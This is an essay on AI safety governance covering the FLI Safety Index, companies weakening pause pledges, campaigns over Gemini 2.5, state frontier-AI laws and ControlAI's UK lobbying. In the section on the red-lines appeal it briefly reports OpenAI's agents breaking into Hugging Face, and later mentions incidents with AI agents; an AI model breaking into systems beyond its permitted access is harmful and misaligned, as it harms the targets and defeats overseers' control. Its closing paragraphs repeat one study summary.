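The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Six of the seven companies in both editions improved, but none by more than 0.26. The institute also changed some of its indicators and experts between editions, so gains that small may not reflect better practice. xAI lost almost half its score and, for the first time since the index began, failed to answer the survey.

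The experts' comments are more worrying than the scores. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider it, depending on what its competitors were doing. The companies can argue that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Google had already warned in its February 2025 framework that some precautions are worth much less unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to pause.

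The Seoul commitments do not clearly forbid such changes, because they let companies revise their approach as long as they explain why. This seriously limits trackers, since a framework can still be accurately listed as "published" after the company has removed its most important promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

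The index also has weaknesses. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. For example, it relied on Anthropic's own survey answer when it recorded that the company had "substantially implemented" its framework. One indicator measures whether a company answered that survey, and another measures whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could disagree with that call and still keep every promise it made in Seoul.

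The survey may be the most useful part of the exercise, because companies disclose things in it that they had no duty to publish. Regulators and journalists can do more with these facts than with a letter grade such as a C. OpenAI admitted that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

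There is little sign that repeated grading steadily improves companies' behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how much companies disclose, covered six companies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. These rankings only compare companies with each other, so they don't show whether companies as a whole disclosed more, but they do show that a good early score doesn't guarantee later openness. The companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2026 also had a stronger motive than a grade, since legal deadlines in the EU and the US were approaching.

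### A letter about one model

PauseAI UK, a campaign group, concentrated on one company, Google DeepMind, and one of its models. Volunteers emailed their representatives, and on 29 August 2025 the group published an open letter in which 60 politicians from the UK's parliaments and assemblies accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

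The complaint was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to everyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a timeline. In early April a Google manager said the company regarded the release as "experimental". On 16 April Google published a model card, a short report on how it had built and tested the model. The card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added that there had been some, but did not name them. It would not tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute was one of them.

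In their letter, the politicians relied mainly on paragraph VIII, where they had a good case. Google had promised to explain whether and how governments took part in assessing its models, then declined to do so. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the commitments set no deadline for model reports. The letter also overstated a 22-day gap as "a month". The politicians seem to have understood that the text was too loose, because they asked Google to count any publicly available model as deployed, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name outside testers and the dates of their tests.

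Google DeepMind denied breaking its promises. Its spokesperson told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. Press coverage of the letter also established that the institute had no access to the model before its release. Google had avoided the question in April, so the campaign probably deserves some credit for getting an answer.

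The British government, which had helped announce the commitments, was gentler. An MP had asked in July for its view of Google's compliance, and Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)).

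Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) in November 2025, and The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* linked to it on launch day. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named outside testers of Gemini 3 and widened its partnership with the UK institute to include research as well as testing. These changes match much of what the letter asked for, but Google had other reasons to make them. Journalists had been criticising its reports since April, and it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It had also said in May, well before the letter, that a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 would follow. The letter may have helped, but showing how much would take evidence from inside the company.

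### Advice on running the summits

Some researchers wanted the summits themselves to follow up on promises. A month before the Paris meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) that political attention could wane and the series could lose its focus. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the work, and organisers of earlier summits contributed at a workshop. The thirty authors included researchers from Chinese and Western institutions and two people from Google DeepMind.

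One proposal would split each summit into two tracks. A core group of countries that lead in advanced AI, along with the leading companies, would work on governing the most capable systems. A larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public, on an agenda set by the host. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together so that each summit continued some of the last one's work, and a small team would stay on from one summit to the next. Officials and technical experts would also meet between summits, partly to track progress on earlier promises.

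Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, reviewed what had happened. Set against the original advice, the record is poor:

| Recommendation, January 2025 | Adopted by July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Keep the focus on advanced AI | No. The New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI |
| Run two tracks with different participants | No |
| Have three successive hosts plan the agenda together | No. Each host still sets its own |
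| Keep a small team from summit to summit | No. The secretariat is still ad hoc |
| Hold annual summits with technical meetings in between | Partly. Summits are roughly annual, but the authors are still asking for the technical meetings |
| Choose hosts two years ahead, by vote | Partly. Governments have announced hosts through 2028 |

The two partial successes are weak evidence of influence. The summits were already roughly annual when the researchers wrote, and continuing the series would have required finding hosts anyway. The main proposals would have required the hosts to give something up. France and India both used their summits to promote national priorities, which would have been harder if two other governments had helped plan the agenda.

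Even if adopted in full, the proposals would have created fairly mild oversight, because hosts would have kept the final say over what their summits delivered and companies would have sat in the group that tracked their own promises. But a small team with a list of past commitments could at least have asked Mistral publicly at every summit where its framework was. Velasco and her colleagues have renewed most of their proposals, so the Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit could still adopt them.

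### Consultations and the trouble with counting successes

Outside groups also tried to influence the Paris summit by telling its organisers what people wanted. Sciences Po, Make.org, the AI and Society Institute and France's National Digital Council helped to run a public consultation that also gathered views from over 200 expert organisations. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), a report by Renaissance Numérique and the think tank The Future Society, lists how to hold companies to their commitments as one of the main concerns.

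The two organisations took the results to an event at the summit, where 61 participants suggested ways to fill the gaps. They then asked civil-society groups to rank ten proposals, and 44 groups replied. A group's first choice received ten points, its second nine, and so on. Legally binding "red lines" for dangerous systems came first, with an average of 7.25 points. Independent audits, along with checks on safety commitments and penalties for breaking them, came second with 6.52. Regular high-level summits came last with 3.16. The sample was small and self-selected, but it seems that people who work on AI governance would rather see companies' existing promises enforced than attend more meetings where companies make new ones.

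Jeanmaire and her colleagues credited the Paris summit with partly addressing the gaps, citing a new foundation called Current AI, observatories to study AI's effects on work, and a leaderboard for the energy use of AI models. The organisers of a consultation can count matches like these and announce that a summit implemented some percentage of their recommendations, but even a figure well over half would not show that the consultation influenced the summit.

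One difficulty is that the hosts may already have planned the same things. France had made the future of work one of the summit's themes, so it might well have set up the observatories even if nobody had been consulted. The percentage also depends on how the organisers divide up their recommendations and how generously they judge the results. A leaderboard and a system of compulsory audits count as one recommendation each, although governments will find the leaderboard far easier to accept. If a summit adopts only the easy proposals, the percentage can be high even if the companies carry on as before.

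A better test is whether the hosts did something they had previously resisted or had not thought of, especially if they copied the details. Jeanmaire and her colleagues made a proposal that could be tested this way when they urged India to create a way to verify at its own summit whether earlier safety commitments had been fulfilled. The companies in New Delhi instead made new, milder promises, and IAPS noted that several still had not published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

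## What can campaigns achieve when national leaders oppose or ignore regulation?

Outside groups couldn't make the Indian summit hosts check whether companies had kept their Seoul promises, and they had even less influence over the White House, which opposed most AI regulation from January 2025. Campaigners facing such leaders can appeal to the public, usually with an open letter, and hope that leaders notice, or they can take their case to an institution the leader doesn't control, such as a state legislature or another country's parliament. Open letters have helped draw attention to AI safety but have rarely led governments to do what the signatories asked. Campaigning in other institutions has produced binding laws, though so far only in a few American states.

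### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Silicon Valley did not heed the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). No government imposed a pause either.

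Some politicians did respond. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the signatories' concerns, though not the more alarmist ones. They asked the American and EU presidents to convene a global summit on AI. Britain held one that November, although the members had not asked it to.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Because it made no specific demands, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promptly replied that his government was looking at it very carefully, and about a week later he announced what became the Bletchley summit.

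The statement probably made a summit on AI safety easier to justify in public, but Sunak had already heard the argument from people with better access to him than most campaigners have. He had met the same three company heads on 24 May, and Downing Street's account of that meeting mentioned "existential threats".

### Two appeals in the quiet period

The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety launched the next big appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025).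 More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. Bengio and Maria Ressa signed several months before they became co-chairs of the UN scientific panel.

The organisers chose not to endorse any particular red line. They gave examples, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or releasing agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign. Z.ai signed, for instance, although by June 2026 it hadn't published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. But the call gave interested foreign ministers no draft agreement to work from, a serious gap with a deadline only fifteen months away.

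By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. The closest they came was a joint declaration on 21 September, in which Finland, Norway and twenty other governments said that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the new concern but wanted enforceable measures such as licensing. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The declaration came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in is a more obvious explanation for it than the year-old appeal.

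The Future of Life Institute launched a more drastic appeal on 22 October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000. The organisers had recruited across the political spectrum, and the initial signatories listed in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A politician in either party could therefore support the idea without seeming to join the other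 side.

A year later, no country had a law specifically on superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). But on 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

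Sanders knew the campaigners. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) includes a photograph of him speaking eight days earlier at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference that the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects. That doesn't show who persuaded whom, and the bill is stricter than the institute's statement, which would allow the ban to end one day. The statement may have helped more modestly, by letting a senator who proposed a ban in 2026 point to a long list of respectable people who already wanted one.

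### How campaigners get round a hostile government

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described what advocates do when their own government won't listen. They called it the boomerang pattern:

1. A government ignores or silences groups in its own country.
2. The groups send evidence to allies abroad.
3. The allies persuade their own governments, or an international body, to take an interest.
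4. Those governments or bodies put pressure on the first government from outside.

During military rule in the 1970s, Argentine human rights groups sent evidence of disappearances to foreign organisations, and the United States cut military aid to Argentina.

Keck and Sikkink thought the method worked best when the target had something to lose, such as aid, trade or its reputation. It also helped if the harm was physical and the person responsible was easy to identify. AI safety campaigns meet neither condition well, because few foreign governments can withhold anything the United States badly needs, and the worst harms campaigners warn about haven't happened.

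AI campaigners have therefore relied more on a related tactic that political scientists call venue shopping, in which advocates look for another institution with the power to decide the matter. California is an obvious choice because many frontier developers have their headquarters there. A company that has to write a safety framework for California is also unlikely to write a weaker one for other places. But this works only if the national government leaves the states free to legislate, and in 2025 it nearly stopped them from doing so.

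### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, as had 260 state legislators from all fifty states and seventeen Republican governors. Child-safety groups, trade unions, musicians' organisations and AI safety groups such as Encode also campaigned against it. So did Bannon, which helped with Republicans. Publicity alone made some difference. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause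 was in it, and said she would otherwise have voted no.

Much of this would have happened without any campaign. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers and needed little prompting from think tanks. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed removing the ban, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The size of the vote is also a misleading measure of opposition to the ban, because its supporters had little reason to keep defending it once it had clearly lost. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

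The previous two days provide better evidence that outsiders mattered. On 29 June Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. Critics, including child-safety advocates, objected that another phrase in the text would make the exceptions nearly useless, and she abandoned the deal the next day. Cruz blamed outside interests, though he had a motive to do so. But her state's interests alone don't easily explain why Blackburn accepted a compromise and then changed her mind when people attacked its wording.

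AI safety groups benefited from this victory but were not its main cause, since most of the coalition cared more about children, artists or states' rights than about losing control of frontier AI. The dispute continued after the vote, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Why the same kind of defence failed in Brussels

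European campaigners also tried and failed to protect existing rules. The EU's AI Act was due to impose "high-risk" duties from 2 August 2026 on companies whose systems help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Days earlier, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions had warned that the package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

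The EU went ahead, and the final version postponed those duties by 16 months, although the act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August, as Tanner and colleagues record. More than forty chief executives of European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, so in this case industry got most of what it wanted.

The Commission also had a practical argument that campaigners found difficult to answer. The technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. National governments were also worried about competitiveness. The campaigners' most powerful allies in Washington had stood to lose authority if the ban on state laws passed, but in Brussels a delay suited the governments that might have defended the original date, which were partly responsible for missing it.

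The defeat was worse for people concerned about discrimination and workers' rights than for those concerned about frontier AI, because the 16-month delay did not cover the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025.

### From a veto to three state laws

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI also failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

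OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

At the same time, Newsom announced that he would take advice from a group of experts led by Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the three published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, among many other sources. They favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to the government and having third parties check companies' claims, but did not endorse any particular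 bill.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way, mostly about whistleblowers and a public computing centre. In July he added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, citing the experts' report as his reason. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

This is some of the best evidence in AI governance that outside experts influenced a law. Within weeks of the report, the bill changed in the direction the report had recommended, and the legislator who introduced the bill credited the experts. Newsom could also say that the law he was signing was based on advice from people he had picked himself, which he could not have said of SB 1047.

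Still, SB 1047 had already included the main provisions, such as whistleblower protections and incident reports, so the experts did not invent them. Their report seems to have influenced which parts of the rejected bill returned. SB 53 leaves out the most contested parts. It has no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, no special liability for catastrophic harm and no compulsory audits, even though the experts had seen value in outside checks. Most of the largest developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring them was a fairly small burden on those companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

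The campaign for SB 1047 was also worthwhile, even though Newsom vetoed the bill. He convened the experts because he was rejecting a bill that the legislature had passed, and without that bill he would have had little reason to ask them.

Other states then built on California's work. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to SB 53, then signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order against state laws. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The failed SB 1047 also had a 72-hour limit, but New York's lawmakers may not have taken it from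 there, since the EU's data protection law has the same limit.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. SB 1047 had included compulsory audits, but California left them out of SB 53, and Illinois adopted them almost two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kingdon would have recognised this pattern, in which a proposal fails, specialists keep it in circulation, and it later succeeds somewhere with different politics.

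### ControlAI and the British Parliament

Campaigners in Britain have won over many members of parliament but have not yet secured a law. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began contacting politicians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. Its staff emailed members of both houses and of the devolved legislatures, offered each a briefing on the risk of extinction, and then asked them to sign a public statement.

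The statement is three short paragraphs. It opens with the fact that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so the one-sentence letter of 2023 was still useful to campaigners two years later. It ends with a call for the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Keck and Sikkink use the term accountability politics for this tactic of holding leaders to what they have already said.

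*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 125 politicians, 93 of them at Westminster, had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. ControlAI had roughly three people working on this full time. Its supporters in Britain also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these produced only five to ten signatures, so meetings were far more effective than emails.

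ControlAI also works in other countries. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that by March 2026 the organization had briefed 279 lawmakers in total, and that its work had led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

These figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. The comparison by lgonza discloses that its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The 48.5% also doesn't measure persuasion alone, because a politician who agrees to meet an unknown organisation about extinction is probably more open to the subject than one who deletes the email.

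The same comparison, which also covers eight other British campaigns, finds that ControlAI recruited politicians unusually fast. But recruiting them is only a step towards changing the law. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, has the support of 246 parliamentarians after five and a half years but has not yet won the law it wants. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected signatures from 412 MPs and won the Climate Change Act of 2008. It helped that most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem and the main parties were competing to look green.

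ControlAI's supporters in Parliament helped to bring about two debates in the House of Lords. In one, on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven co-sponsors tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

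Sobel went further on 8 September by introducing a bill to ban superintelligence outright. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which warned that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including fifteen former ministers, asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). By May, 93 people at Westminster had signed the milder statement, which asked for regulation rather than a ban, so ControlAI's total of 125 does not measure support for a ban.

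The government rejected the bill but seemed willing to consider narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought he was "overstating the position", since a developer who copies material without permission mainly risks being sued by the copyright owners.

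Parliament's specialists disagreed with him. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model or to make companies report incidents. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so the institute may not see a model before release.

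Burnham's position moved closer to the campaigners', at least on international policy. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, created a cabinet committee on the subject and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what he wants other countries to agree on, including prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. He therefore took up the letter's request to use the G20, but sought something much milder than a ban.

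ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and may have had some influence on this, but there are simpler explanations. The G20 presidency was an obvious opportunity for any prime minister who wanted to lead on AI. Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and to his own AI Security Institute, about systems that could soon improve themselves without human direction. He also thought AI had probably helped with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament in September, presented the government's work on frontier AI as a response to the summer's incidents with AI agents.

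Companies also meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. Over roughly the same period as ControlAI's briefings, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, more than all non-industry organisations combined. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but the gap still matters because ControlAI has mostly persuaded backbenchers, who can hold debates and table amendments but can't decide what the government supports.

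On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out making independent tests of frontier models compulsory before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he worried Britain would lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed a law. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Britain's dependence on American companies thus gave its ministers a reason not to regulate AI, which is close to the reverse of Keck and Sikkink's boomerang, in which Britain would have put pressure on the United States to regulate. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether he is right depends on how much the companies want British customers, which no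 British government has yet tested.

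## What does research show about whether outside groups change government decisions?

Nobody outside the British government knows whether ControlAI's briefing had anything to do with Andy Burnham's promise to seek an international agreement on AI safety. Political scientists have studied outside influence on government for decades, and their best experiments show that outsiders can affect what legislators read and which policies a mayor adopts. No experiment has tested whether outsiders can influence anything as difficult as an international agreement on AI. To study decisions like that, researchers have to rely on weaker methods, which can rule out some explanations but seldom prove one.

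### Why influence is hard to measure

Groups that want to influence governments need money from donors, who like to see results. A group that met a minister in March therefore has good reason to take credit for the minister's speech in June. Sympathetic observers can also give these groups too much credit. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a workshop report, lists national safety institutes and regular summits among the AI safety community's recent successes in influencing governance. The community certainly wanted these things, but company heads had also spoken to the politicians who created them.

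Officials, by contrast, usually want their decisions to look like their own judgement, so they may deny that anyone pressed them. But sometimes it suits them to exaggerate an outsider's role. Gavin Newsom could sign California's SB 53 more easily because he could say that experts had recommended something like it. An official's account is therefore useful evidence only if we allow for what the official gains by giving it.

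Groups also choose their causes. A sensible campaigner with a small budget works on bills that have a chance of passing. If researchers then compare bills that had campaigns with bills that didn't, campaigns will seem to work even if they changed nothing. The comparison can also understate groups' influence when they spend their money on the hardest fights, or when they succeed by stopping a bad bill that is soon forgotten.

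It is hard to tell whether a group changed a government's decision because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the group's efforts, such as what Britain would have done without ControlAI's emails. Researchers can get round this if they have many politicians to study and can decide by lottery which of them hear from a group. With large enough numbers, the two sets of politicians will be much alike in every other way, so a later difference between them is probably due to the contact.

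### Emails about AI policy

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran such a lottery on AI policy in late 2021 with The Future Society, the think tank that later helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US, choosing one of six messages for each at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Some messages told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest gave only the think tank's background, as a control. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The ethics story, for example, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

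The researchers then counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar on AI that December. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Engagement was higher among offices in well-resourced legislatures and among those in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

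These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3% of the control group had responded, a 34% rise would mean about one more response per hundred emails. The control group also heard from the same think tank, so the experiment shows that a good message works better than a dull one, but not how much difference contact from a think tank makes. The experiment also ends at the webinar, well before anyone drafts a bill or votes on one.

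Email trials on other subjects suggest that the best message depends on the audience. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* describes a Danish trial that offered more than 6,000 election candidates a report tailored to them. Candidates opened it more often when the invitation stressed statistics (26.9%) or public opinion (26.5%) than when it stressed news stories or what rival parties were doing. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials on substance use, each with roughly 6,000 to 11,000 emails. The researchers wrote to politicians who had already taken up that subject, but few politicians have taken up the loss of control over AI.

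In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Adam Zelizer (2018) randomly chose which members of a state legislature in the American South would receive research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he worked for a caucus inside the legislature and met about 75 members to brief them on 16 real bills. The center summarized his findings as showing that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, and follow those colleagues when they change their minds. If so, a group might reach a whole legislature by briefing a few respected members. The group's influence would also be harder to measure, because members who never met the group could still pick up its arguments from those who did.

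### What Brazilian mayors did with research

The best evidence that outsiders can change a policy comes from two experiments in Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) ran them with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that trains and represents local governments.

In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores where they lived. They could then give up lottery tickets for a trip to the US in exchange for the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies. Those who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, although about a quarter of officials did not change theirs.

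The second experiment tested whether research changed what governments did. It concerned letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which several randomised trials had already shown to be effective. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took 1,818 mayors who were attending a convention in late 2016 and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session on raising tax revenue.
2. At the session, a local instructor spent 45 minutes explaining the letters and the evidence for them, and handed out a short summary. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came.
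3. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. They reached someone in 81% of them.
4. The researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the others, so that keen mayors who chose to attend could not distort the result. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who actually came.

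Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Across everyone invited, including the majority who did not attend, the average gain was only about four points. Finance officials gave similar answers to mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

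Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well. This matters for think tanks, which tend to believe that their evidence persuades people. In Brazil, the evidence had the backing of Columbia, Harvard and an organisation the mayors trusted, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to having those names on the invitation.

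### From a tax letter to a treaty

An international agreement on frontier AI is harder to adopt than a policy of sending reminder letters. A mayor can send the letters without anyone's permission, they cost little and bring in money, and hardly anyone will campaign against them. An AI agreement needs several governments to act together, and each has to believe that the others will comply. Some companies would lose by it, and legislatures might refuse to ratify it. Reminder letters had also passed repeated trials before anyone recommended them to Brazilian mayors, whereas the UN scientific panel found little evidence about which AI governance measures work.

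The Brazilian result is most relevant where officials fail to act because they don't know what would help. That may be true of a state legislator who has never dealt with AI, or a health ministry that buys a translation system without testing it. It is less relevant to the British and American governments in 2025. They had the information, including from their own institutes for testing frontier models, but gave safety less prominence because they preferred to pursue other goals.

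A campaign group could still learn from these methods. ControlAI can't tell how many of the politicians who signed its statement after a briefing would have signed anyway. It would get better evidence than a signature count by briefing a random half of 200 politicians first and comparing how the two halves spoke and voted over the next six months.

### Which interest groups get their way in Washington

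Researchers can't randomly assign national policies, so they look for patterns across many decisions. The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared these outcomes with the views of middle-income and affluent people and the positions of major interest groups.

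"Testing Theories of American Politics", a 2014 paper by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared how the views of middle-income people, affluent people and organised groups related to US policy decisions. When all three were considered together, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference, while organised groups had more influence. Moving from the strongest opposition to the strongest support among business groups raised the predicted chance that a policy would be adopted by about 43 percentage points. For groups with a mass membership, such as trade unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP, the figure was 24 points.

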